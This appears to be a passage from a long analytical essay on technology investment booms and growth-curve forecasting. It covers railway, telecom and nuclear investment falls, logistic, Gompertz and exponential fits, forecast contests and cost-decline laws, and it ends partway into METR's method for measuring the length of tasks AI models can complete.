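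The industry stabilized in 2004, but spending has never returned to its peak. It reached $102.4 billion in 2022 (USTelecom, *2023 Broadband Capex Report*, 2024) and fell to $89.6 billion in 2024 (USTelecom, *2024 Broadband Capex Report*, 2025). Consumer prices rose by about 80% between 2000 and 2024, so adjusted for general inflation, spending in 2024 was less than half its peak. But equipment has become much cheaper, and each dollar now buys far more capacity.

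### American reactor orders

Orders for nuclear reactors measure what utilities intended to build, so they are more like the railway authorizations than like spending. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 259 orders since 1953, of which utilities later canceled 124. Nearly all the orders came in two waves.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Nuclear generation, TWh |
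|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 8 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 13 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 22 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 38 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 54 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 84 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 114 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 173 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 191 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 251 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 276 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 255 |
| 1980–1995 | 0 | 65 | 673 in 1995 |

Reactor orders fell by 69% between 1967 and 1969, then rose to a new record in 1973. They fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975 and never recovered. A forecaster in 1975 could have cited the recovery from the first fall as a reason to expect another, just as a railway investor in 1850 could have cited the 1830s. More than half of the cancellations came after the last order, as utilities gave up on reactors they had ordered years before.

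Nuclear generation kept growing long after orders stopped, and in 2000 it was 2.7 times as high as in 1978, the year of the last order in the table. At first it grew mainly because utilities were finishing reactors they had already ordered. Capacity hardly changed after 1990, but generation rose by another 31% because operators kept their reactors running for more of the year. Electricity output alone would therefore have shown a growing technology in the 1980s, even though almost nobody in the United States wanted to build new reactors.

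The two reactors at Vogtle are the only ones that American utilities have both ordered and finished since 1978. Rising construction costs kept demand from reviving.

### How far spending fell

The table compares the four falls. Yearly traffic figures for the 1830s boom don't exist, so its last column gives the length of track in service instead.

| Series | Peak | Trough | Fall | Peak regained | Use at the trough, compared with the peak year |
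|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railway spending, 1830s boom | £11.0 million, 1839 | £4.8 million, 1843 | 56% | After 6 years | Track in service 2.1 times as long |
| British railway spending, 1840s boom | £43.9 million, 1847 | £9.0 million, 1856 | 80% | Not by 1860 | Revenue 2.6 times as high |
| US telecom spending | $118.1 billion, 2000 | $57.0 billion, 2003 | 52% | Not by 2024 | World traffic 9 times as high |
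| US reactor orders | 42, 1973 | 0, 1979 | 100% | Never | Nuclear generation 3 times as high |

At every trough in investment, use was higher than it had been at the investment peak. The closest to an exception was nuclear generation, which fell 9% between 1978 and 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, but had passed its 1978 level by 1982. So a crash in investment is weak evidence that people are about to use a technology less.

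The middle two falls in the table look worse than they were. Telecom spending in 2003 was slightly higher than in 1996, before the boom, and railway spending in 1856 was almost twice its 1844 level. In both cases investment fell back to roughly its ordinary pace. The level before a boom may therefore be a better guide to the trough than the level at its peak, but this rests on only two cases, and reactor orders fell to zero.

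A milder crash can also take a long time to reverse, as the twelve-year slump in American business spending on computers did after 2000.

### The booms people remember

We can't use these cases to estimate how often build-outs end in a crash, because they are famous for having crashed. Suppose that 30 out of 100 build-outs crash, and that historians write about all 30 but only 10 of the 70 that don't. Their readers would see a crash rate of 75% instead of 30%.

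American telecom companies increased their spending by 80% in the 19 years after 2003, paying for mobile broadband and home fiber, though few people would list this period among the great investment booms. The largest yearly drop was 9%, during the recession of 2009. Nothing like the crash of 2000 to 2003 happened again, although Noam had warned that the industry might be entering a chronic pattern of booms and busts.

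Perez's five revolutions have the same selection problem. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, try to avoid it by including major technologies whether or not they produced a bubble. Their publisher describes a sample of 88 technologies over 150 years, and their introduction lists 58 that are suitable for comparison. They conclude that a major innovation can produce a bubble but doesn't have to. Four conditions make a bubble more likely: great uncertainty about the innovation, publicly traded companies that specialize in it, a persuasive story about its future, and inexperienced investors.

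Goldfarb and Kirsch identify bubbles by share prices, which don't always move with construction or use. In one of their examples, shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Americans kept buying radios, and the proportion of homes with one rose from about 40% in 1930 to over 80% in 1940. Reactor orders, by contrast, collapsed without a famous stock-market bubble, since most of the buyers were regulated utilities. A count of share-price bubbles could therefore easily miss one of the most complete investment collapses on record.

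The condition about inexperienced investors doesn't fit the British railways very well. Campbell and Turner used lists of people who had pledged money to new lines and found that merchants provided 31% of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, provided 1.2%. Railway insiders also invested heavily but did no better than other experienced investors. This evidence is limited because the list from the height of the boom includes only people who pledged £2,000 or more, which leaves out most small investors. The lists still show that experienced people put large sums into lines that could not earn the profits they expected.

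## Whether early data can reveal the right curve

An exponential, a logistic and a Gompertz curve can all fit the early data on a technology's growth for a long time, so forecasters may be unable to tell which one it will follow. Historians can tell which curve a past technology followed because they have most of the record.

### How close the curves lie

Far below its ceiling K, a logistic curve y follows the exponential K exp(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives exactly 1 − y/K, so the logistic is below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. The gap is 1% when the logistic is at 1% of its ceiling, 10% when it is at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point.

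The gap is even harder to see in practice, because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate removes most of the difference. An exponential can stay within about 1.3% of the logistic all the way from 1% to 10% of the ceiling.

Few technology records are that accurate. Two counts of the solar power added in 2025 differ by about 10%, and two counts of Greek mobile subscriptions in 2004 differ by more than 20%. When Modis updated a curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that some of his old figures had changed by up to 80%. Undercounting by the same percentage every year doesn't change growth rates, but errors that vary from year to year can easily hide a gap of 1.3%.

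Even perfect data might not reveal the right curve. Three exact measurements determine a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster knows that it is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows down. While such a process is below 0.5, no number of exact measurements can distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. Something similar could happen with a new product if its first buyers are enthusiasts, because forecasters may learn nothing from their behavior about the cautious majority who determine the ceiling.

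### One series, three forecasts

The number of cars in the Netherlands shows how much the choice of curve matters. Franses reports in *The Gompertz Curve* that the country had 1.273 million cars in 1965, 1.502 million in 1966, 1.696 million in 1967, 1.952 million in 1968 and 2.212 million in 1969. The table gives the results of fitting each curve to these five figures by least squares on their logarithms.

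| Curve | Typical miss, 1965–69 | Ceiling | Forecast for 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.0% | None | 8.7 million |
| Logistic | 0.7% | 5.4 million | 4.5 million |
| Gompertz | 0.6% | 13.5 million | 5.3 million |

All three curves fit the data to within about 1%, yet the highest forecast was nearly twice the lowest. The logistic curve's forecast was closest to the actual 1979 number, 4.3 million.

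Its ceiling was much less reliable. Logistic curves with ceilings anywhere from 4.3 to 7 million fit the five figures almost equally well. Adding the figures for 1964 and 1970 lowers the best-fitting ceiling from 5.4 to 4.3 million. The country passed that level in 1979 and now has about 9 million cars.

A high r² on early data does not mean the fitted curve is reliable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French Covid-19 cases from March 2020, varying the first and last days of the data. Every fit had an r² above 0.99, but leaving out the most recent days shifted the curves considerably.

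### Growth-rate plots and the Franses test

The curves are easier to tell apart when the growth rate is plotted instead of the quantity itself. An exponential's growth rate is a flat line. A logistic's growth rate falls in a straight line when plotted against the level, and a Gompertz's falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the level.

These plots can also show that no single curve fits the data. A single logistic curve would produce one straight line, but *Global population* reports that the growth rate of world population, plotted against population size, falls on two straight lines that meet around 1970.

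Growth rates magnify errors in the data. If one year's count is 1% too high, that year's growth comes out about one percentage point too high and the next year's about one point too low. The Dutch figures grew by 18%, 13%, 15% and 13%. Growth was probably slowing, but four rates are too few and too uneven to tell whether it was falling linearly with the level or with the level's logarithm.

Franses (1994), in *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves*, turned the idea into a formal test. If g is the yearly change in ln y, the test fits the equation

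ln g = δ + γt + τt²

where δ, γ and τ are constants. On a Gompertz curve, growth shrinks by the same percentage every year, so ln g falls in a straight line and τ should be about zero. On a logistic, ln g hardly moves at first and then falls, so the line bends downward and τ should be negative. The forecaster needs no estimate of the ceiling and doesn't have to hold back any data.

Franses tried the test on the number of tractors in Spain from the early 1950s to the mid-1970s, which earlier researchers had thought followed a logistic curve. The estimate of τ was negative and 3.74 times its standard error in size, and a ratio of about 2 is usually enough to rule out chance. For Dutch cars up to 1989, the ratio was 1.03, so the test did not reject a Gompertz curve.

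A Gompertz curve fitted to that longer record levels off at about 6.2 million cars, also far below today's number. So a curve can pass the test and still have the wrong ceiling. The test only compares two curves, and it can't use years in which the quantity fell.

The test also needs data that extend well up the curve. As a logistic rises from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, ln g falls by less than 0.1. With growth of 13% a year, random errors of 1% in the counts would move ln g by about that much from one year to the next.

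### How errors move the ceiling

A least-squares fit depends on whether the forecaster measures errors in numbers of cars or in percentages. Errors in numbers of cars tend to be largest in the latest years, so those years have the most influence, whereas percentage errors give every year equal weight. For the seven Dutch figures from 1964 to 1970, the logistic ceiling is about 4.5 million cars using errors in numbers of cars and 4.3 million using percentage errors.

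The difference is small because the number of cars had only slightly more than doubled. In a series that has grown a hundredfold, a 5% error in the final year is five times as large as the first figure, so a fit based on absolute errors gives the early years almost no weight.

The right choice depends on where the errors come from. Rounding to the nearest thousand produces absolute errors, which are of similar size every year, while an agency that misses a varying share of sales produces errors proportional to sales. Sandberg and colleagues point out that absolute errors do more damage to early data, because the quantities being measured are still small.

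Modis warns that fitting programs are generally biased toward low ceilings, and that noisy data make the bias worse. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent figures the most weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) measured the uncertainty in logistic fits by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

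The estimate is much worse when the data cover less of the curve. In *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, Debecker and Modis (2020) reproduce their earlier results for data covering only the first 20%. A fit with a 10% lower speed can have up to twice the ceiling. Even these conditions are favorable, because the simulated data came from a logistic curve.

Marketing researchers found a similar bias in the Bass model of innovation and imitation. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, began by noting that the ceiling estimated in published studies was often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. This pattern was suspicious because researchers were unlikely to have kept studying products just as their markets filled up.

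When the Bass model was refitted to twelve innovations, with later observations added step by step, each 10% rise in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the coefficient of imitation by about 10%. Even in simulations where the model was exactly right, the fits could put the ceiling 20% too low and imitation 30% too high, because the data contained too little information for the number of constants being estimated. Making the model more flexible made the estimates drift more.

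Raising every ceiling by a fixed percentage can't fix this. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on how skewed the adoption curve is. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, except for processes that slow sharply while still small.

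### The American population forecast of 1920

The biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed published the classic example in 1920. They fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of about 197 million people. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) explains that Pearl and Reed did the calculations in 1919, before the 1920 census results were available.

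The table compares their curve with the counts in *U.S. Population Data*, a Texas A&M University handout.

| Census | Curve, millions | Count, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 |

For thirty years the forecast was never off by more than 4%. In 1950 there was good reason to trust its ceiling, but the population passed it less than twenty years later. Birth rates had risen after the Second World War, and immigration later increased. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* notes that Pearl and Reed themselves thought a population might grow in a series of logistic steps, starting a new one well before the old one leveled off.

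The curve's inflection point fell in 1914, just after the last census used to fit it, and its ceiling was 2.1 times that census's count. Sandberg and colleagues find that early logistic fits typically put the inflection point close to the present, and therefore the ceiling close to twice the current level, until the real inflection point arrives.

Pearl and Reed's data also appeared to meet Debecker and Modis's condition almost exactly. The 1910 population was 47% of the estimated ceiling, so the rule would suggest a true ceiling of no more than about 240 million. But the Texas A&M handout fits a logistic to the censuses through 2000 and gets a ceiling of 443 million. If that is right, the 1910 data covered only 21% of the curve. The rule is less useful when the ceiling is uncertain, because forecasters need to know the ceiling to work out how much of the curve their data cover.

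### Modeling the process

The best alternative is to work out what drives the growth and what will stop it. In a simple epidemic model where people mix at random, new infections start to decline once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that fraction is two thirds. A forecaster can estimate R₀ from how the disease spreads, long before growth in case counts slows. Aircraft engineers could similarly learn about the limits on speed from heat and drag.

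Sandberg and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps. They took five noisy readings from the first part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the curve's speed, and 1.04 when they knew it. The improvement is modest, and the test was easy because their method began by treating all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, which made its average guess correct before it saw any data.

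A sound model can still fail if the limit it assumes changes. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert reasoned that oil production must peak because oil is finite. He correctly predicted an American peak around 1970, but world production kept growing after the peak he expected between 1985 and 2000. American production passed its 1970 level in 2018, after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. The limit changed because the amount of oil worth extracting depends on prices and technology.

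### Expecting a trend to last as long again

When nobody understands a process well enough to model it, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this default Lindy's law in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). For example, if a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely, but it would be an astonishing coincidence if the sign said 100,000 years ago.

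The rule assumes that you encounter the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least x more if that fraction is no more than T/(T + x). The probability is therefore

T/(T + x)

Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least another seven is 50%. He uses these figures against people who confidently expect AI progress to level off soon. But the same formula gives only a 41% chance of at least ten more years, so it doesn't support confident forecasts of long growth either. The middle half of the probability lies between 2.3 and 21 more years, which is too wide a range for most plans. The median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite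 under this formula.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, the median estimate is that it will last 14 more years, and the chance that it ends within two years falls to 12.5%. The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Trends tend to be large and famous by the time people ask whether they will last, and that may be late in their lives.

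Most importantly, the rule applies only when you know nothing else about the timescale. Nobody expects a woman of 90 to live to 180, because we know how long people live. AI forecasters know something about chip supply, electricity and the cost of data centers, and Alexander agrees that a good model of these would be better than his default. Sandberg and colleagues also urge caution with such rules, and add that the reasoning doesn't carry over from time to size, because a saturating quantity is near zero or its ceiling most of the time and near the halfway level only briefly.

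The rule also doesn't indicate what happens when a trend ends. Growth might stop, slow down or speed up.

In 1965 the jet speed record had been rising for twenty years, so the rule gave an even chance that it would keep rising until 1985, but the rise was nearly over. In 1985 Moore's two-year doubling was ten years old, so the rule gave it an even chance of lasting until 1995, and it lasted for decades longer. Neither case refutes the rule, since half of all trends should end before the median and half after it.

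## How often early fits picked the right family

No established success rate exists for choosing the right curve family early in a technology's history. Researchers have instead run tests in which they hide the last part of a record, fit several curves to the rest, and rank the curves by how far their forecasts miss the hidden figures. These tests can't show which family was right, because a real technology has no known equation to check against. The most practical definition of the right family is the one that best predicts the hidden years.

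### Contests on telephones and other products

In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested 17 curves on 25 records of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted each curve to 20 years of a record and forecast the next 10 or 11, a long holdout for this field. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and a "local" logistic did significantly better than more complicated curves, such as FLOG, a flexible logistic whose inflection point can move.

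A local logistic starts each forecast from the latest actual figure. Suppose a fitted curve puts this year's ownership at 40%, but the actual figure is 44%. An ordinary logistic forecast continues from 40%, while a local one continues from 44% and uses the fitted curve only for the growth that follows.

Since the logistic and the Gompertz were both among the winners, the contest gives little help in choosing between them. It also began with a quantity that almost everyone expected to level off, so it didn't test whether a forecaster can tell early that a ceiling exists.

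The success of these simple curves doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues that the more flexible Bertalanffy–Richards curve forecasts best. Twenty yearly figures may be too few to estimate that curve's extra constant well, even if the constant describes something real.

Peg Young's earlier *Technological Growth Curves* (1993) compared nine curves on data series with different characteristics. In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) cites it among several studies in which growth models performed differently between situations. That makes it less likely that one curve is best overall, though a forecaster might still do well by matching the curve to the kind of data.

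Meade and Islam tested how well this matching works in *Technological Forecasting* (1998). They collected 29 curves from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then generated artificial data from known curves and tried to identify the right curve by how closely each candidate fit and how stable it was. Identifying a class of plausible curves was easier than identifying the best one.

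They therefore combined the forecasts of several curves, and the combinations tended to do better than their individual curves. This is encouraging, but the artificial data came from growth curves of the kind being tested, whereas a real technology can grow in a way that none of the 29 curves allows.

Combining forecasts works best when some are too high and others too low. The three forecasts of Dutch car numbers for 1979 were all too high, so averaging them couldn't cancel their errors. Their average was 6.2 million, further from the actual 4.3 million than either S-curve's forecast. It was still closer than the exponential's forecast, so averaging would have helped a forecaster who might otherwise have chosen the exponential.

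In their 2001 review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam concluded that no single curve is best for every process and that simpler curves tend to forecast better. They also found that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat.

In *An Evaluation of the Extended Logistic, Simple Logistic, and Gompertz Models*, however, Trappey and Wu found that a curve with a moving ceiling forecast better than those with fixed ones. They tested three curves on Taiwanese records of color televisions, telephones, ADSL (broadband over telephone lines) and mobile internet, holding out the last five figures of each (five years for televisions and telephones, five quarters for the internet services). The logistic with a moving ceiling forecast those figures best in all four cases, the Gompertz came second and the simple logistic third.

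The margins varied widely. For televisions, the average errors were 0.25, 0.42 and 0.45 percentage points. Nearly every household already had a television, so any sensible curve would have been close. For telephones, the errors were 0.5, 1.3 and 1.7 points. The differences were much larger for the internet services, where the result depended heavily on the ceiling that Trappey and Wu assumed for the two simpler curves.

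The "extended logistic" performed best in Trappey and Wu's comparison, but a curve with the same name was among the weaker ones in Meade and Islam's earlier comparison on telephone data. Trappey and Wu suggest that the Swedish telephone data in the earlier study were too close to a straight line. But the two studies may not have tested the same curve, since MacRae notes that the Bass curve is sometimes called the "extended logistic".

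MacRae ran a similar comparison on 25 technologies in decline. Of the four curves tested, the Bass and logistic were consistently the best, ahead of the Gompertz and log-logistic. Over short horizons, however, a straight line through the last three figures matched or beat them. A panel of British managers who saw the data as a table also outperformed every curve, though those who saw it as a graph did less well.

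### The Step And Wait model

The contests above mostly concern adoption. Sood and colleagues tested performance instead. They included an exponential alongside the S-curves, so their contest comes closest to testing whether a forecaster should expect a ceiling at all. They collected 804 yearly figures on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, displays, printers, data transfer and car batteries. Each figure was the performance of the best product on sale, in units such as light per watt or dots per square inch.

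Their own model, Step And Wait, assumes that performance stays flat for a while, jumps, and stays flat again. One part predicts how long the next wait will be, and another predicts the size of the next jump. Both parts combine the technology's own history with that of the other technologies. Leaving aside adjustments for market conditions, the forecast for the next wait simplifies to

expected wait = w × (own average wait) + (1 − w) × (typical wait)

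where w = n/(n + s), n is the number of jumps so far, and s is a constant estimated from all the technologies. Suppose s is 2 and the typical wait is six years. A technology that has jumped twice, after waits of two and four years, has an average wait of three years. Its weight w is one half, so the model expects the next jump after 4.5 years. If it had jumped eight times with the same average wait, w would be 0.8 and the expected wait 3.6 years. A brand-new technology has no history, so its forecast is simply the typical six years.

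The model then adjusts these forecasts using market information, such as when the technology appeared and how many rivals it has. Newer technologies tended to make larger and more frequent jumps, while those with more competitors made smaller, less frequent ones. The estimates range widely, from incandescent lamps, which improved by about 12% per jump with nearly 20 years between jumps, to inkjet printers, which improved about 2.5-fold every 2.2 years.

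Sood and colleagues held out the last five years of each record and compared the Step And Wait model with several alternatives, including a forecast that performance would not change. They also gave the standard curves two advantages that forecasters don't normally give them. They fitted each type of curve to all the technologies together, so that long records could inform the estimates for short ones, and they produced a second version that used the same market information as Step And Wait.

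The table gives the median error across technologies, in natural logarithms.

| Forecast | Without market information | With market information |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

An error of 0.24 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.27, and an error of 0.45 means a factor of 1.57. Without market information, all four smooth curves, which were supposed to predict improvement, did worse than a forecast of no change.

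The main reason is probably that many technologies didn't improve during the test. With market information, Step And Wait had an error of zero, to two decimal places, for five technologies, including arc-discharge lamps and optical disks. Its median error was zero in the first two test years, 2005 and 2006. A model that predicts long flat periods is exactly right in years without improvement, while a smooth curve that is still rising is slightly wrong in each of them.

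Step And Wait came first, but its lead depends partly on how you measure error. Without market information, its median error was 0.20, modestly better than the 0.24 from assuming no change. Adding market information cut its median error to 0.13, but raised its error from 0.05 to 0.07 on another measure, which scales each error by the level of performance. At 0.07, it tied with the logistic, the Gompertz and the exponential.

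The ranking of the smooth curves was even less stable. The exponential was the worst of the four without market information and narrowly the best when the number of competitors and a few similar facts were added. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for any one family.

Five years is also a short time for a technology such as the incandescent lamp, whose record begins in 1879. A no-change forecast would do much worse over twenty years for any technology that keeps improving. The contest therefore tests short-term forecasts made from mostly long records, which is nearly the opposite of fitting a curve early and extending it far ahead.

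### Forecasts without a ceiling

Other researchers used curves without ceilings. They studied costs, which can keep halving without reaching zero, and asked how well a steady rate of decline predicts future costs. Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested six rules on 62 technologies. The rules included a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

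*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the two were roughly tied for first place. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) adds that when records were short, fitting more than one constant often made Nagy and colleagues' forecasts worse.

The two rules tied because they give different forecasts only if production growth changes. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and each doubling takes two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, which is an exponential decline. Lafond and colleagues found that production growth was usually steady in their own 51 products, and the two rules again performed about equally well.

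The test gave Wright's law some help by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. The paper also mentions a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior. Which law is right matters for policy, because only Wright's law implies that a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it.

Farmer and Lafond asked how large the errors of an exponential forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

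ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + random shock

where μ is the average yearly change. Each forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average rate of recent years. In an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure and costs soon return to the line. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent, so errors accumulate.

If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error, as a multiple of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

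((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (h + h²/m)

In the second bracket, the h term comes from new shocks after the forecast. The h²/m term comes from misestimating the trend, and this error grows every year. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the trend term is larger than the shock term. The first bracket accounts for having to estimate the size of the shocks and is close to 1 for long records.

The next table shows the factor by which the formula predicts a forecast would typically miss, for a technology whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 10%.

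| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 15 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 4.11 | 2.09 |

These figures are too optimistic for real technologies. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they allowed for those runs, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well over nearly the whole range. They could then estimate probabilities, such as a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

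Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. The standard deviation of the yearly shocks was about 2 percentage points plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. An exponential forecast for computer memory is therefore much less certain than one for household appliances, even if an exponential is the right curve for both.

Farmer and Lafond also tried longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, and the forecast errors shrank about as much as they would if the underlying rate of progress were constant. If most of the technologies had been slowing steadily, old data would have been misleading and short records should have done better. This is decent evidence for exponential decline in costs over a decade or two. The data for forecasts more than 11 years ahead are thin, but there were signs that costs fell slightly less than forecast, as they would if progress were gradually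 slowing.

The choice of technologies also helped the exponential forecasts. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the time would not have known which to drop. Because the test included no S-curve, it can show that exponentials forecast costs reasonably well, but not that they forecast better than a curve with a limit.

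In several comparisons, forecasts were better when they started from the latest figure, whichever family did best. The local logistic and the random walk both start there, and Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons. Sood and colleagues shifted all their smooth curves to pass through the last known figure, which generally reduced the errors.

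### A tally of the results

Some of these contests report results for each series, so we can count how often one family beat another on held-out data. The counts below come from the version of Sood and colleagues' contest that used market information, the only version with results for each technology. The logistic–Gompertz row also includes Trappey and Wu's four series and the two studies of Greek mobile phones, one of which favored the logistic and the other the Gompertz.

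| Comparison | Tests | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential against logistic | 25 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Logistic against Gompertz | 31 | 16 | 12 | 3 |

Coin tosses could plausibly have produced either result. Among all four of Sood and colleagues' smooth curves, the exponential has the smallest error for nine technologies, the logistic for five, the Bass for four and the Gompertz for three, with ties for first place in the other four. A forecaster who always chose the exponential would have had the best curve, or one tied for best, for 11 of the 25 technologies (44%), more often than with any other curve.

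That 44% doesn't measure how often early fits succeed, because it comes from forecasts made late in most of the records and from always choosing the same curve. A real forecaster would look at the data before choosing, which might raise or lower the rate. The results don't show which, because they cover every curve without identifying the one a forecaster would have picked from the early fit.

The 25 technologies are also not independent, because technologies in the same market tend to behave alike. Eight of the exponential's 11 successes are lamps and printers, so a different choice of markets could easily have put another family ahead.

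In the same figures, picking the best of the four smooth curves every time would have given a median error of 0.12, compared with 0.30 for always using the exponential. This overstates the benefit of choosing correctly, because the forecast that looks best in hindsight is often just the luckiest of the four. Step And Wait achieved 0.13 without hindsight.

All four smooth curves missed by a factor of about 1.9 or more for light-emitting diodes, laser printers, thermal printers, magneto-optical disks and semiconductor memory, so no choice among them would have helped. Step And Wait did no better on these five, with errors between 0.86 and 1.61 (factors of about 2.4 to 5), which suggests that predicting a particular jump is much harder than expecting jumps in general.

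### Wrong family or wrong ceiling

A forecaster can correctly choose an S-curve and still fail by misjudging its ceiling. Trappey and Wu's results for internet services can be used to compare the errors from choosing the wrong curve and the wrong ceiling, because they fitted the same curves with different ceilings. The errors below are averages over the five held-out quarters, in percentage points.

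| Service | Assumed ceiling | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADSL | 100% | 28.5 | 10.4 |
| ADSL | 50% | 16.9 | 6.7 |
| ADSL | 30% | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Mobile internet | 100% | 24.0 | 6.3 |
| Mobile internet | 50% | 5.0 | 1.5 |

For mobile internet, lowering the logistic's ceiling from 100% to 50% cut its error by 19 points. Switching to a Gompertz and keeping the ceiling at 100% cut the error by almost 18. Either change would have removed most of the error, so it can't be cleanly split between the curve family and the ceiling. The Gompertz approaches its ceiling slowly, so a ceiling that is too high adds less error over a few quarters.

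A good ceiling could make up for a worse family. For both ADSL and mobile internet, the logistic with the lowest ceiling beat the Gompertz with a ceiling of 100%. But nobody could have been sure in 2005 which ceiling to use. The moving-ceiling curve didn't need one in advance, and its errors were only 1.4 points for ADSL and 1.2 for mobile internet.

In longer forecasts, ceilings have more often been too low, as they were for hybrid corn in Louisiana, the American population and South Korean mobile phones. A logistic with a higher ceiling could have described much of the later growth in each case. If solar power does eventually level off, the International Energy Agency made a similar mistake when it forecast flat annual solar additions.

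Other fits failed because the curve family was wrong. An S-curve fitted to fixed telephone lines would have failed with any ceiling, and the exponential that failed for aircraft speed had no ceiling to adjust.

Forecasters who set a ceiling too low usually find out when the quantity passes it. It is harder to tell that a forecast of endless growth is wrong, because when growth stops, it may only have paused.

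## AI capability: which curve fits

The most widely cited chart of AI progress comes from METR, a research nonprofit. It shows the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Most AI tests report a percentage of correct answers, which must level off even if the technology keeps improving. Task length has no upper limit, so METR's chart can show whether growth is slowing down, holding steady or speeding up, at least until METR runs out of long tasks.

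### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI models. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

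Each model then attempts each task several times. METR's Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the equation that turns the results into a horizon:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

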